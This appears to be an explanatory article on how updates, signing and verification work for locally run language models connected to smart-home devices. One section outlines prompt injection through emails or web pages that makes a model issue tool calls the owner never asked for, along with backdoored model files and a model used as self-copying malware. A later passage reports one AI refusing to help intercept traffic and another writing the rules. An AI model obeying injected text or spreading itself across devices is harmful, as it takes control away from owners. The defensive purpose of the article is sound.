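# Security updates for locally run language models, and how such models could take control of connected devices

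## What a local model consists of and what it can reach

A local model is a language model that runs on the user's own phone, computer, home server or appliance. Most people instead use language models through an app that sends their words to a company's data centre and shows the reply. Once a local model's files are on the user's hardware, it needs no internet connection. People choose local models mostly for privacy, for use where connections are poor, and to avoid paying per request. Some also connect the model to lights, thermostats, ovens and locks so that they can operate these devices by voice.

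A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) gives smart-home owners a similar explanation and warns that a wrong prediction looks exactly like a right one. A model's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model small enough to run on an ordinary home computer has a few billion weights.

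Some local models come with the device, so its owner never picks a model file. Apple described two such models in 2026, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. The larger model doesn't fit in the device's working memory, so its full set of weights is stored in flash storage and only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Other local models are open-weight models, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as models whose weights the public can download. Anyone who has the weights can also copy and alter them. People usually get them from a model repository, an online service for model files, of which Hugging Face is the best known. Most of these releases leave out the training data and code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). A user can therefore run and change the model, but cannot retrain it from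 scratch to check where its behaviour came from.

### The four parts of an installation

A home controller is the software or box that sends commands to household devices. Examples include Google Home and Home Assistant, which is free software that people run on a small computer at home. Under Home Assistant's instructions for adding a local model, titled *Ollama*, the user puts the model on a separate server and then connects it to Home Assistant. The complete setup has four parts: a model file, a runtime, a program that turns the model's output into actions, and the device.

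The model file holds the weights and the settings a program needs to use them. GGUF is a common format. According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, a GGUF file contains the weights, a description of the model's architecture, the vocabulary (a table that converts text into the numbered fragments the model works on) and, usually, a chat template. The chat template is a short script that arranges the user's words and any standing instructions in the layout the model expects. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the original weights, can come in its own GGUF file.

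*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested four open-weight models, whose files ranged from 2.8 gigabytes for a model with 4 billion weights to 9.1 gigabytes for one with 14 billion. That is between five and six bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, a usual precision for published models, the larger one would take 28 gigabytes. Storing the weights with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it is the reason such models fit on a home computer. Whoever does the conversion also becomes part of the supply chain. All four files in the study came from a community account on Hugging Face, not from the companies that trained the models.

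The runtime is the program that loads the model file and runs the model. Ollama and llama.cpp are two widely used runtimes. A file of weights does nothing until a runtime loads it, and the runtime has bugs like any other software. Ibrahim and colleagues trace a single request through model-loading code, two kinds of parser, the chat template, working memory and stored application data. In the Home Assistant setup, the runtime is on a computer in the home network and waits for requests. Home Assistant suggests a 4-billion-weight model from the Qwen family. If the server does not have the chosen model yet, saving the settings starts the download, and the user probably does not think of this as accepting a file of several billion numbers from a stranger.

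The connecting program, here Home Assistant, contains the tools, which are small functions, each with a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs. The connection does not depend on where the model runs. Home Assistant's *llama.cpp* explains how to attach several other runtimes, and the same steps work for DeepSeek's cloud service.

A connected device has its own built-in software, called firmware. A lamp's firmware handles an "off" command the same way whether it comes from a phone app, a timer or a language model.

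### One request, from voice to lamp

Suppose someone in the living room says "turn off the lamp". A speech-to-text program converts the sound into words. The language model has no part in this step, according to Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI*. Home Assistant then compares the words with any trigger sentences the owner has defined, and if one matches, the model never receives the request. Home Assistant also has a built-in matcher that doesn't use AI and works from a predetermined list of mostly household commands, according to its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). Because this matcher is faster than the model, the owner can have it try requests first. Assume that this owner has not, and that the request goes to the model.

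Home Assistant sends the runtime the owner's standing instructions, a list of the devices the model may use, descriptions of the tools, and the sentence, all as text. The runtime formats this text with the chat template, splits it into tokens and runs the model on them. The model produces a tool call, which is structured output that another program reads as a request to act. Ollama's *Tool calling* shows a tool call as the name of a function followed by its arguments, which here might be `turn_off` with the argument `lamp`.

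The lamp is still on. Home Assistant finds the named tool, checks the arguments against the inputs the tool accepts, and runs its own code, which sends the command. The lamp's firmware then cuts the power to the bulb. Home Assistant passes the result back to the model as text, the model produces a reply such as "The lamp is off", and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. The returned text is the model's only information about the lamp. Home Assistant's developer documentation describes this division of labour, in which the model supplies a name and arguments and the tool performs the operation. The sample code there allows up to ten rounds of this exchange per request, so one sentence can set off several actions.

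Without Home Assistant, the same model could produce the same `turn_off` line, but it would only appear as text on a screen. This was roughly the situation until June 2024. Owners could already chat with a language model through Home Assistant, but Home Assistant explained that month that the model could not control anything before release 2024.6. The release added this ability by changing Home Assistant's code, not any model's weights. It covered models from OpenAI and Google, while models running on Ollama could still only be used for chat. Owners can still choose a conversation-only setting. Home Assistant suggests setting up one local model twice, with tools for running the house and without them for conversation, because small models may not manage both reliably.

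A model is usually connected to devices through tool calls, but a model without tools can still affect a device if another program acts on what it writes. In an example from Home Assistant's 2024 article, the controller sends the model the details of each new song, with a question about whether it is country music. If the answer starts with "yes", a rule that the owner wrote makes the controller skip the song. Anyone checking an installation therefore has to look for such programs as well as for tools.

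In normal use, device-control tools reach only the devices the owner has exposed to the voice assistant. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) gives the example of exposing the sensor that detects whether a door is closed but not the lock. For local models, Home Assistant recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities (its word for individual sensors and controls) because smaller models make more mistakes.

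Other people may also be able to reach the model, because the runtime accepts requests over a network. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could contact. The count does not separate homes from companies. A stranger who finds such a server may be able to use its model, but that alone does not let them control the lamp, because the tools for doing so are in the home controller.

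### What it means to patch each part

To patch the runtime or the home controller, a programmer finds the faulty lines of code, rewrites them and publishes a new version. A patch for the lamp replaces its firmware, which is also code, but the manufacturer has to supply the patch and the lamp has to be able to accept it.

To fix a model that obeys instructions it should ignore, the supplier has to train it further, ship new weights or an adapter, and then test whether the behaviour has changed. There is no faulty line of code to rewrite, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. The model file also contains settings, such as the chat template, that the supplier can correct without changing the weights, though this still requires a new file.

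| Part | What a fix replaces or adds | Who supplies it in the lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Weights, an adapter, or settings such as the chat template | The model's developer, or whoever converted the file |
| Runtime | Program code | The Ollama project |
| Home controller | Program code | The Home Assistant project |
| Lamp | Firmware | The lamp's manufacturer |

These suppliers release updates on separate schedules. Home Assistant numbers its releases by year and month, and it already warns developers of add-on tools in its documentation that some older ways of writing a tool will stop working in releases 2027.10 and 2027.11. Those dates are unrelated to when the next Qwen model appears or whether the lamp's manufacturer is still in business. Fixing one part also does little for the others. The newest version of Ollama will still run a tampered model, and a better model does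 not fix a security hole in the lamp's firmware. Updates are simpler on a phone with a built-in model, since one company can often ship the model and the software around it through the same update channel.

### Three ways a model could come to control a device

In one case, an attacker misleads a model that the owner has given access to the device. All four parts are genuine. The attacker places text in an email, a calendar entry or a web page that the model will later process, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The model outputs a tool call that the owner never asked for, and the home controller carries it out because it has the same form as any other call. The attacker can do whatever the owner's settings allow the model to do, but no more. Updating the runtime does not help much, since no code has malfunctioned.

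In another, someone alters the model at the developer, during quantisation, at the repository or on the way to the user. The change might add a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. An altered model still has only the tools that the owner gave it, so the limits on a misled assistant also apply here, unless the file attacks the runtime itself. Ibrahim and colleagues consider, among other adversaries, a malicious provider who supplies a malformed model file to an otherwise normal runtime. If such a file ran the attacker's code, the code would have whatever access the runtime has on that computer, and would not be limited to the devices the owner exposed to the model.

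In the remaining case, an attacker uses a model as malware, which is software made to damage, disrupt or get into a computer system without permission. The model breaks into devices that nobody connected it to by guessing passwords or exploiting flaws in firmware. It still needs a program to turn its output into actions, but the attacker supplies that program, with tools that run commands on a network. The victim may have no language model in the house. Settings in the home controller offer little protection because the attack need not pass through it, so security depends heavily on the devices' passwords and firmware. The attacker might add the devices to a botnet, a large group of compromised devices used together, or have the model copy itself to any machine with room for the weights.

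Evidence for one of these cases is not evidence for the others. For example, if hidden text in an email makes an assistant switch on a heater, that shows a weakness in how the assistant handles text, but not whether any model can break into a camera.

### What the provider can no longer do

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor requests, replace the weights for every user at once, and switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy of an open-weight model that someone runs at home, because that copy does not depend on the company's servers. Tse and colleagues write that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only where the people building on it adopt it. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but cannot undo the release, because deleting the file from a repository leaves every downloaded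 copy in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible, and adds that users can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily.

Tse and colleagues are writing about the most capable open-weight models, the largest of which need far more computing power than a household has. They are not worried about a 4-billion-weight model that operates lamps, but the point about recall still applies to it, because that point depends only on people being able to copy a file.

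A developer's loss of control over a model depends more on open weights than on local computation. Apple's models also run on the user's device, but they come as part of the operating system, and Apple can replace them in a later version. Apple has less control over them than it would over models on a server, because a device that misses the update keeps the old model.

Many users choose a local model because no provider is involved. Nobody can change the model without their knowledge or withdraw it because it has stopped making money. Their requests also stay out of a company's logs. However, the software on the user's own machine may keep copies, since Ibrahim and colleagues recovered the text of prompts from the runtime's memory after the model had finished answering. A household that never updates its model will still have the same one in ten years, with the flaws it had when it was downloaded.

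## How updates reach phones, PCs and home servers

Local models receive updates in two ways. In a vendor-managed system, the maker of the operating system or browser picks the model, builds each new version and installs it. Apple, Google and Microsoft all run such systems. In a self-managed system, the owner downloads a runtime and a model file separately and replaces each one when they choose to. Most home servers running Ollama or llama.cpp work this way. One household can have both, for example a phone whose model changed last month and a home server whose model has stayed the same since someone set it up.

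### From the vendor to the device

The vendor first trains the new version and compresses it to fit the hardware. Apple compressed its 2026 models with quantisation-aware training, which trains a model to work with fewer bits per weight. The vendor then packages the files, digitally signs them so that devices can check them, and puts them on its servers. It sometimes offers them to a small share of devices before the rest. Each device checks that it has suitable hardware, a recent enough operating system and enough free space. It then downloads the files, verifies them, switches to the new model and deletes the old one.

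One new version of a model can come as several packages. Microsoft's local language model, Phi Silica, runs on Copilot+ PCs (Windows computers with a separate processor for AI work). Microsoft's public release list includes three Phi Silica packages dated 26 June 2025. Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026), the notice for an August 2026 version, applies only to PCs with Intel processors, so the separate packages are probably for different makes of chip.

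The model files are large. Apple asks for up to 14 GB of storage for its AI features on its most capable devices and up to 8 GB on most others. Chrome's model takes up about 4 GB, but Android Authority reports that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space to download it.

### What starts a download

On Apple devices, the model changes when the owner updates the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a change log for app developers, lists one new on-device model with iOS 26.4, in February 2026, and another with iOS 27, which Apple announced that June. However, the model files download separately from the operating system. iDrop News' *Apple Resolves Issues with AI Models in iPhone 17 Lineup* reports that some buyers of new iPhones could not get the models at first, and that Apple restored the downloads by changing its servers, without an iOS update. Apple could therefore probably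 ship a new model between operating system releases, but its change log lists no such release in 2026.

Microsoft updates its models more often. Windows Update automatically downloads and installs new versions of Phi Silica if the PC already has the latest cumulative update for Windows. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026) found that this happens quietly once every few weeks. Microsoft's own list shows a similar pace, with new versions in late April, late May and late June 2025.

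In Chrome, a website can start the first download. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) sets out the sequence for Gemini Nano, Google's small model for phones and browsers:

1. A website or extension calls one of Chrome's built-in AI functions, such as the one that summarises text.
2. Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate how fast the computer is.
3. Depending on the result, Chrome downloads a larger version of the model (about 4 billion weights) or a smaller one (about 2 billion), or runs the model on the main processor. If the computer is too weak for any of these, Chrome downloads nothing.
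4. From then on, Chrome looks for a new model every time the browser starts, and for new adapters every day.

The download continues even if the user closes the tab that triggered it. It can also start without any request for AI features. On a new user profile with scam detection active, a website can trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available.

On Android, a system service called AICore manages Gemini Nano and keeps one copy of the model for all apps to share. An app can check through AICore whether a feature is ready and request the download if it isn't. Google's Chrome guide does not cover AICore, so the guide's rules on updates, version numbers and deletion may not apply to phones.

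### Whether the owner can refuse

Chrome users at first had little choice about whether the browser downloaded its local model, Gemini Nano. In October 2025, vvanglro hulk (2025), in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*, described turning off every Gemini Nano setting and deleting the model folder, but Chrome later downloaded the model again. In a statement published in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, Google confirmed that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024. Android Authority has since reported that users can turn off the on-device AI features in Chrome's settings. But Thomas Steiner, who works with outside developers for Google, told Mummery (2026), in *What's the best way to prematurely terminate a model download*, that users cannot stop a download once it has begun.

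Apple may have moved in the opposite direction. Under iOS 26, Apple Intelligence (Apple's name for its AI features) was optional, and UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026) told staff and students that turning it off also removed the models from the device. Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* then reported that the switch had disappeared from the first test version of iOS 27. A first test version is weak evidence about the finished product, but Apple's support page for the finished release describes the features as arriving automatically with the update and does not mention a way to turn them all off. Organisations that manage their employees' devices have more control. An Apple product manager explained in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that these organisations can turn off individual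 features. However, they cannot allow only the features that run on the device.

A Windows owner can use the "Text and image generation" privacy setting to stop individual apps from using the local models, but this does not remove the models. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* counted nine AI components in August 2026. Only the image generator was removable, and only since late July. Brink's *Uninstall AI Components on Windows 11 PC* lists several test versions of Windows that have an uninstall button for Phi Silica, and Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* confirms the button. These accounts are consistent if the button had not yet reached ordinary users in August. A later update might restore a removed component, as Notebookcheck found no Microsoft page explaining whether this happens.

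### Finding out which version is installed

Windows identifies model updates most clearly. Its update history shows the full version number of each Phi Silica update, such as 1.2608.951.0, and a settings page lists the AI components. A security adviser could tell Windows users to check for a particular version number, as they would for a browser.

Chrome also shows the version, but only on a little-known internal page, `chrome://on-device-internals`. When Ellis (2025) asked about versions on a Google mailing list, Steiner answered that users would not know when an update happened and that Google deliberately hides the version from websites. So if a website's summaries suddenly get worse, the site can't check whether the model has changed.

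Apple's developer guidance uses the operating system's version in place of a model version. The sample code in *Updating prompts for new model versions* picks one set of instructions for iOS 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4 onwards. This works as long as Apple changes the model only in operating system updates.

### Going back to an older model

An update can improve a model overall but make it worse at something its user relies on. When Apple's graders compared the 3-billion-weight model of 2026 with the 2025 version, they preferred the new answer on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. Someone who relies on the model for prompts like those in the second group might reasonably want the old version back.

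None of the three companies describes a way to return to an earlier model. Google explains how Chrome downloads, replaces and deletes Gemini Nano, but not how to restore an earlier version. Microsoft's notice for the August update names the update it replaces but does not explain how to return to it. Apple provides the older model only during the beta programme, the test period before a release, and advises developers to record its answers while they still can. An iPhone owner would have to reinstall the old version of iOS to get the old model back, and Apple blocks this soon after each new release.

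These restrictions also help security, because an attacker who could restore an old model could bring back any flaws the update had removed. But if the update itself causes a problem, users have to wait for the vendor to release another one.

### Updating a self-managed installation

Ollama's desktop app for Windows and macOS downloads new versions of itself and installs them when the user restarts it. An attacker could also target the updater itself. On Linux, which most home servers use, the owner usually has to run the installation script again or fetch a new container (a package that holds the program and everything it needs). These updates don't change the models. Ollama downloads a model only when the owner, or a program such as Home Assistant, tells it to, and then keeps using the copy on disk. If a program sends a request to a model that is missing, Ollama returns an error instead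 of downloading it.

The llama.cpp project publishes numbered builds, often several in a day. Many people compile the program themselves or get it through a package manager, so how current their copy is depends on how often they update it. LM Studio, a desktop app for running local models, has separate versions for the app, the engine that runs the model (often a version of llama.cpp) and the model files. Users can keep several engine versions installed and switch between them, which helps when a new engine handles a particular model badly.

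A model on disk normally stays unchanged because the runtime reads it as data. Nothing in a GGUF file makes the runtime check for a newer version. If the publisher corrects a faulty chat template, only people who download the file again get the correction, and the publisher has no list of users to notify.

Updating the runtime can also make existing model files unusable. In August 2023, llama.cpp adopted the GGUF format and dropped its previous one, so owners of older files had to convert them or download them again. More often, an old runtime cannot load a newly released model, so the owner updates the runtime. A household that is happy with its old model doesn't have this reason to update, and its runtime may go unpatched for years.

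### Names that move and files that do not

Model repositories let people download a model by name, and the publisher can change the file behind that name. Ollama's names have a tag after a colon, as in `qwen3:4b`. The tag points to a manifest, which lists the parts of the model with a hash of each. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and changing one byte of the file gives a different hash. If the publisher moves the tag to a new manifest, two people who download `qwen3:4b` months apart may get different weights under the same name. They can check by comparing the short ID that Ollama shows beside each model, which comes from the manifest's hash.

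Hugging Face stores each model in a repository that records every change. Users who request the `main` version get the newest files. They can instead "pin" a model by requesting a particular commit, which is one recorded state of the repository, and they will get the same files every time for as long as the files remain online.

Pinning a model to a specific commit protects a server against unwanted changes. If an attacker takes over the publisher's account and replaces the model, the server still gets the old file. Pinning doesn't help if the file was already bad when the owner pinned it. A pinned server also misses fixes, so someone has to watch for new versions, test them and update the pin.

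A model on disk normally stays the same, but versions of llama.cpp from 2025 could download a new one when the server restarted, even if the owner thought of the model as fixed. If the owner started the program with the name of a Hugging Face repository, it compared the stored copy with the one online and downloaded the new file if the two differed. Starting the program in offline mode or with the location of a model file prevents this.

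Returning to an earlier version of a model is easy if the owner prepared for it, and often difficult otherwise. After Ollama downloads a new version under an existing name, it deletes any parts of the old one that no other name uses. Copying the model to a second name with `ollama cp` before updating keeps the old version available, and takes almost no extra space until the new one arrives. With llama.cpp or LM Studio, the owner can keep the old file.

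### Surviving an interrupted installation

A power cut halfway through an update could leave a device with half of the old software and half of the new. Many phones and home servers avoid this by keeping two slots for the operating system:

1. The device runs from slot A while the updater writes the new version to slot B.
2. The updater checks slot B and marks it as the one to try at the next restart.
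3. The device restarts from slot B.
4. If the new system starts properly, it marks slot B as good. If it fails several times, the device goes back to slot A.

Android and Home Assistant's own operating system both use this method. A power cut during the first step does no harm, since slot A is still complete. The device may be able to return to the old version only for a short time. To save space, many newer Android phones store only the differences between the two versions and merge them into a single copy once the new system has started.

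The slots hold the operating system, but a downloaded model usually sits in ordinary storage, so it needs its own protection. Chrome keeps using the current model while it downloads the new one, then switches without a restart. Google warns that a request running during the switch may fail. Apple also seems to keep old and new models side by side for a while, since its storage notes say that models can take up extra space during and shortly after an update, as new ones are downloaded and old ones removed. Ollama puts the new manifest in place only after it has downloaded and checked every part, so an interrupted download leaves the old model working.

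All of these methods test whether the software starts or the file is complete, so a model that starts normally and then unlocks the door for the wrong person would pass.

| System | Who decides when the model changes | Who checks the new version | How fast it arrives | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models | Apple, once the owner updates the operating system | Apple, and app developers during the test period | With some operating system releases | Apple describes no way to restore only the model |
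| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Google | Google | Chrome looks for updates each time it starts | Google describes no way to restore an older version |
| Phi Silica in Windows | Microsoft | Microsoft | Every few weeks | Microsoft's update notice gives no way back |
| Ollama | The owner | The owner; Ollama checks only that the files match their hashes | When the owner downloads the model again, which may be never | Easy if the owner kept a copy under another name |
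| llama.cpp | The owner, or the publisher if the owner starts it with a repository name | The owner | At once, at the next restart, or never | Easy if the owner kept the old file |
| LM Studio | The owner | The owner | When the owner downloads a new file | Easy if the owner kept the old file |

### Devices that were offline

A device without a connection keeps the model it has. This is convenient where there is no signal, but it is a risk if the model has a known flaw, because the vendor cannot send an update to a device that is switched off or disconnected.

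When a device reconnects, Chrome resumes an interrupted model download from where it stopped. If the user had closed the browser, the download resumes as long as they reopen it within 30 days. Each update to Chrome's model contains the complete model, because the weights can differ so much between versions that computing and applying only the changes would be slow. A laptop that has missed five versions should therefore need only the newest one. A Windows PC must install the latest cumulative update before it can receive the new Phi Silica, and an Apple device gets its new model through an operating system update, so on both the model may be among the last things to be updated.

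Chrome also deletes Gemini Nano if free disk space runs low, even in the middle of a session, and does not download it again until a website or extension requests it.

A self-managed server can stay offline permanently. It then gets updates only if someone downloads a new model on another computer, checks its hash and carries it over on a USB stick.

### Adapters that depend on one model version

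An adapter adjusts the weights of a particular model, so when those weights change, the adapter is no longer compatible. Chrome uses adapters for some features, including proofreading, and each new version of Gemini Nano needs a new set. Google makes both the model and these adapters, so it can release them together.

Until 2026, Apple also let outside developers train adapters for its on-device model. *Foundation Models adapter training* told them to train a separate adapter for each version of the training toolkit, because each version matched a particular range of operating systems. Training one required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with graphics processors, and Apple suggested more than 5,000 examples for a complex task. Each adapter took up about 160 MB, and developers were supposed to keep them on a server so that each phone downloaded only the one that fitted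 its model.

Apple then ended support for custom adapters with the version 27 operating systems, according to an Apple engineer's reply in *Adapter Problem*, a thread about an adapter that would not load. Developers can use Apple's model unmodified or supply a complete model of their own. Apple had suggested using adapters to make the model follow a specific policy, among other uses. An app that relies on an adapter for this loses it when the phone's owner installs iOS 27, so its developer has to enforce the policy another way before then.

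## How a device checks that an update is genuine

Before a device installs an update, it has to check that the files came from the right supplier, that nobody has changed them since, and that they are not an old version with known flaws. An encrypted connection to the supplier's server does part of this, but it protects the files only in transit, so it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the server or the owner carries the files over on a USB stick. Well-designed update systems therefore send proof along with the files.

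### The check, step by step

Suppose a company sells a home device that runs a language model locally. The device has version 11 of the model, and the company wants to ship version 12, which consists of a weights file and a separate chat template file.

1. The company computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same value.
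2. The company writes a manifest with the version number, the names of the two files and the hash of each.
3. The company signs the manifest with its private key, which it keeps secret.
4. The box downloads everything and verifies the signature with the company's public key, which the company put on the box at the factory. A public key can check signatures but can't make them.
5. The box compares the version number in the manifest with the highest version it has accepted so far.
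6. The box hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.
7. If every check succeeds, the box installs the update.

Let $M$ be the manifest, $\sigma$ its signature and $pk$ the public key on the box. Let $v(M)$ be the version number in the manifest and $v_{\max}$ the highest version accepted so far. For each file $f_i$, the manifest lists a hash $h_i$, and $H$ is the hash function. The condition for acceptance is:

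$$\text{accept} \iff \text{Verify}(pk, M, \sigma) = 1 \;\wedge\; v(M) > v_{\max} \;\wedge\; H(f_i) = h_i \text{ for every } i$$

If the company signed the two files separately, an attacker could pair the new weights with the old template, and both signatures would still be valid. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signed manifest for all of a model's files. It also recommends a separate hash for each file of a large model, so that a computer can calculate several hashes at once and skip files it doesn't use.

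A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and settings when the publisher has signed only the weights. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user's software verifies all of it, but the paper reports that publishers of open models rarely sign whole releases. A GGUF file usually contains both the weights and the chat template, so one hash covers both.

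### Five attacks on one update

| What the attacker does, or what goes wrong | File hashes | Signature | Version number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | Fail | Passes | Passes | Rejected |
| Changes the weights and the manifest | Pass | Fails | Passes | Rejected |
| Sends an old version with its real signature | Pass | Passes | Fails | Rejected |
| Steals the company's private key | Pass | Passes | Passes | Installed |
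| The company signs a bad model | Pass | Passes | Passes | Installed |

If an attacker changes one byte of the weights, the file no longer matches its hash. The device can detect the mismatch without testing the model, even if the change has no visible effect.

The attacker can fix the mismatch by writing the new hash into the manifest. But then the manifest no longer matches the company's signature, and the attacker can't produce a new signature without the private key. An unsigned hash published on the download page gives little protection against someone who controls that page, since they can replace the hash along with the file.

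In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an old update that the company signed, such as version 9, which has a flaw that version 10 fixed. The signature is valid, so the device can detect the attack only by comparing the update's version number with $v_{\max}$, the highest version it has accepted. The device must therefore store $v_{\max}$ where an attacker can't reset it. Android phones, for example, keep a similar number for the operating system in tamper-resistant storage.

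Rollback protection also stops owners with good reasons to return to the old model. If the version 9 weights are safe, the company can release them again as version 13. It can also store a separate minimum version on the box and raise it only when a release fixes a security flaw, so that owners can go back as far as that minimum.

A thief with the private key can write and sign a manifest for version 13 that lists the hash of any weights they like. They still have to get the files to the box, for example by taking over the company's server. The box then can't distinguish the thief's update from a genuine one. The company also needs a way to make every box reject the stolen key, and it can't use that key to sign the instruction.

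In the last row of the table, the company has signed a bad model, and every check works as designed. The company may have trained the model on poisoned data, or an insider may have altered the weights before the company signed them. The hashes match because these are the files the company meant to send, the signature is valid because the company made it, and the version number is new. A signature shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since, but not whether the model is safe. CoSAI accepts this limit and tells publishers to test their models as well as sign them. Researchers have built backdoored models that would pass every check in the table.

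In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers inserted their code into the company's software while the company was building it, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys, but it fits the last row better.

### Separate keys, thresholds and expiry dates

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open design for update systems that remain partly safe after a key theft. It divides the company's signing work among four roles, each with its own keys:

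- The root role lists the valid keys for every role and the number of signatures each role needs. Its keys normally stay offline.
- The targets role lists the files in the update, with their sizes and hashes.
- The snapshot role lists the current version of the targets lists, so that an attacker can't combine lists from different dates.
- The timestamp role names the latest snapshot. Its signature expires quickly, often within days, so its key has to be on a server that can sign again and again.

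The required number of signatures is the threshold. If $K_r$ is the set of keys for role $r$, $t_r$ its threshold and $\sigma_k$ the signature made with key $k$, the device accepts a document $M$ from that role only if

$$|\{k \in K_r : \text{Verify}(k, M, \sigma_k) = 1\}| \ge t_r \quad \text{and} \quad \text{now} < \text{expiry}(M)$$

Suppose the box company adopts TUF and requires signatures from two of three targets keys. Someone who steals only one of these keys can't get the box to accept a false model. The holders of the root keys then sign a new root document that leaves out the stolen key. The box accepts this document if it has signatures from enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. Someone who steals the timestamp key can hide new updates for a while, but can't make the box install anything the company didn't approve.

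Expiry dates deal with an attack that the simpler check misses. An attacker who controls the network can block version 12, so that the box keeps running version 11 and its flaws. The box receives nothing false, so the simpler check has nothing to reject. Under TUF, the last timestamp expires, and the box can warn its owner that it has received nothing recent from the company. This requires a correct clock. A home server that is offline on purpose needs longer expiry dates, or it will warn its owner constantly.

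TUF doesn't help when the right people sign a bad model, because they hold as many keys as the threshold requires.

### The key a device starts with

All of these checks work only if the device already has the right public key. A supplier can put the key on the device at the factory or include it in the operating system. If the device instead downloads the key during setup, that download needs protection too.

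Tom's Hardware's *Dev hacks Coway air purifier to cut it off from the cloud* describes how, in late 2026, developer Scott J. Goldman found that his Coway air purifier, an Airmega IconS, had no such protection. During setup, the purifier downloads a root certificate, which holds the public key it uses to decide which servers to trust. It requests this certificate over plain HTTP, so anyone who controls the network between the purifier and the server can read and change the reply.

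Goldman routed the purifier's traffic through a program on his own computer, which replied with a certificate he had made. The purifier accepted the certificate and, from then on, accepted his computer as Coway's server. When it requested its own certificate and private key, he substituted a key of his own. The purifier's later encrypted connections relied on that key.

He did this to make the purifier work with Home Assistant without Coway's cloud service, which had been unreliable and had banned his account for weeks. His software now runs a local replacement for the service. Coway's app can no longer control the purifier, and firmware updates don't work yet. He found that the purifier receives the addresses of its certificates over Bluetooth during setup, so his finished version sends it the address of the home server.

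An attacker could have used the same weakness, but probably only during setup and while on the local network, on the route to the server or within Bluetooth range. Goldman gained control of the purifier's commands, but he did not show that it would install false firmware. The purifier might check firmware signatures separately, using a key from the factory. Goldman tested only this model, which Coway has discontinued.

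Language models did some of the work. Claude refused to help intercept the traffic, but ChatGPT wrote the firewall rules. Another AI system, which Goldman did not name, rebuilt the Bluetooth setup in about 20 minutes. He estimated that doing this by hand would have taken him hours or days.

### Signatures for open-weight models

Apple, Google and Microsoft control both ends of their update systems, so each can sign a model and make the device check the signature. With an open-weight model, the developer, the repository and the runtime's authors are usually separate, so the device can check a model's signature only if they use a common format.

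*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. It argues that users of open models, like users of open-source software, depend on the work of many strangers and can check very little of it. An attacker might replace a model with malware. A developer might train a model with a vulnerable version of a software framework, or on poisoned data. The paper reports that attackers have already exploited some of these risks. It proposes that publishers sign their models, along with statements about the datasets they used.

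The proposal works best against file replacement, because a false file won't have the right signature. It is weaker against bad training data. A signed statement that a model was trained on a certain dataset shows who made the claim, but that person could be lying or mistaken. CoSAI answers that users can stop trusting a publisher whose claims turn out to be false. This helps protect them from the publisher's later models but doesn't undo any harm already done.

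OpenSSF Model Signing is the most developed format for such signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of the accompanying tool on 4 April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool works with models of any format or size. The publisher can sign with an ordinary pair of keys, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software.

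The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it. It stores the signature and the manifest in a separate file next to the model, so the model's format doesn't have to change. To verify the model, the user's computer checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest. CoSAI recommends doing this right after the download and ideally again just before the runtime loads the model, since something on the computer may have changed the files in between.

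The format lacks some of TUF's protections. It ties a set of files to a signer, but does not by itself stop an attacker from offering last year's signed model as the newest one. A runtime that updated models automatically would also need to check the version.

### Signing with an identity and a public log

A publisher who signs with an ordinary private key has to keep it safe for years. Sigstore removes this burden by tying each signature to an account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for a model:

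1. The publisher, or the program that trains the model, logs in with an existing account.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that connects this account to a new key. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The publisher signs the model's manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can read. Operators can add entries to it but can't remove or change old ones without leaving evidence.
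5. The publisher uploads the model with the certificate and proof that the log contains the entry.

A user can verify the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

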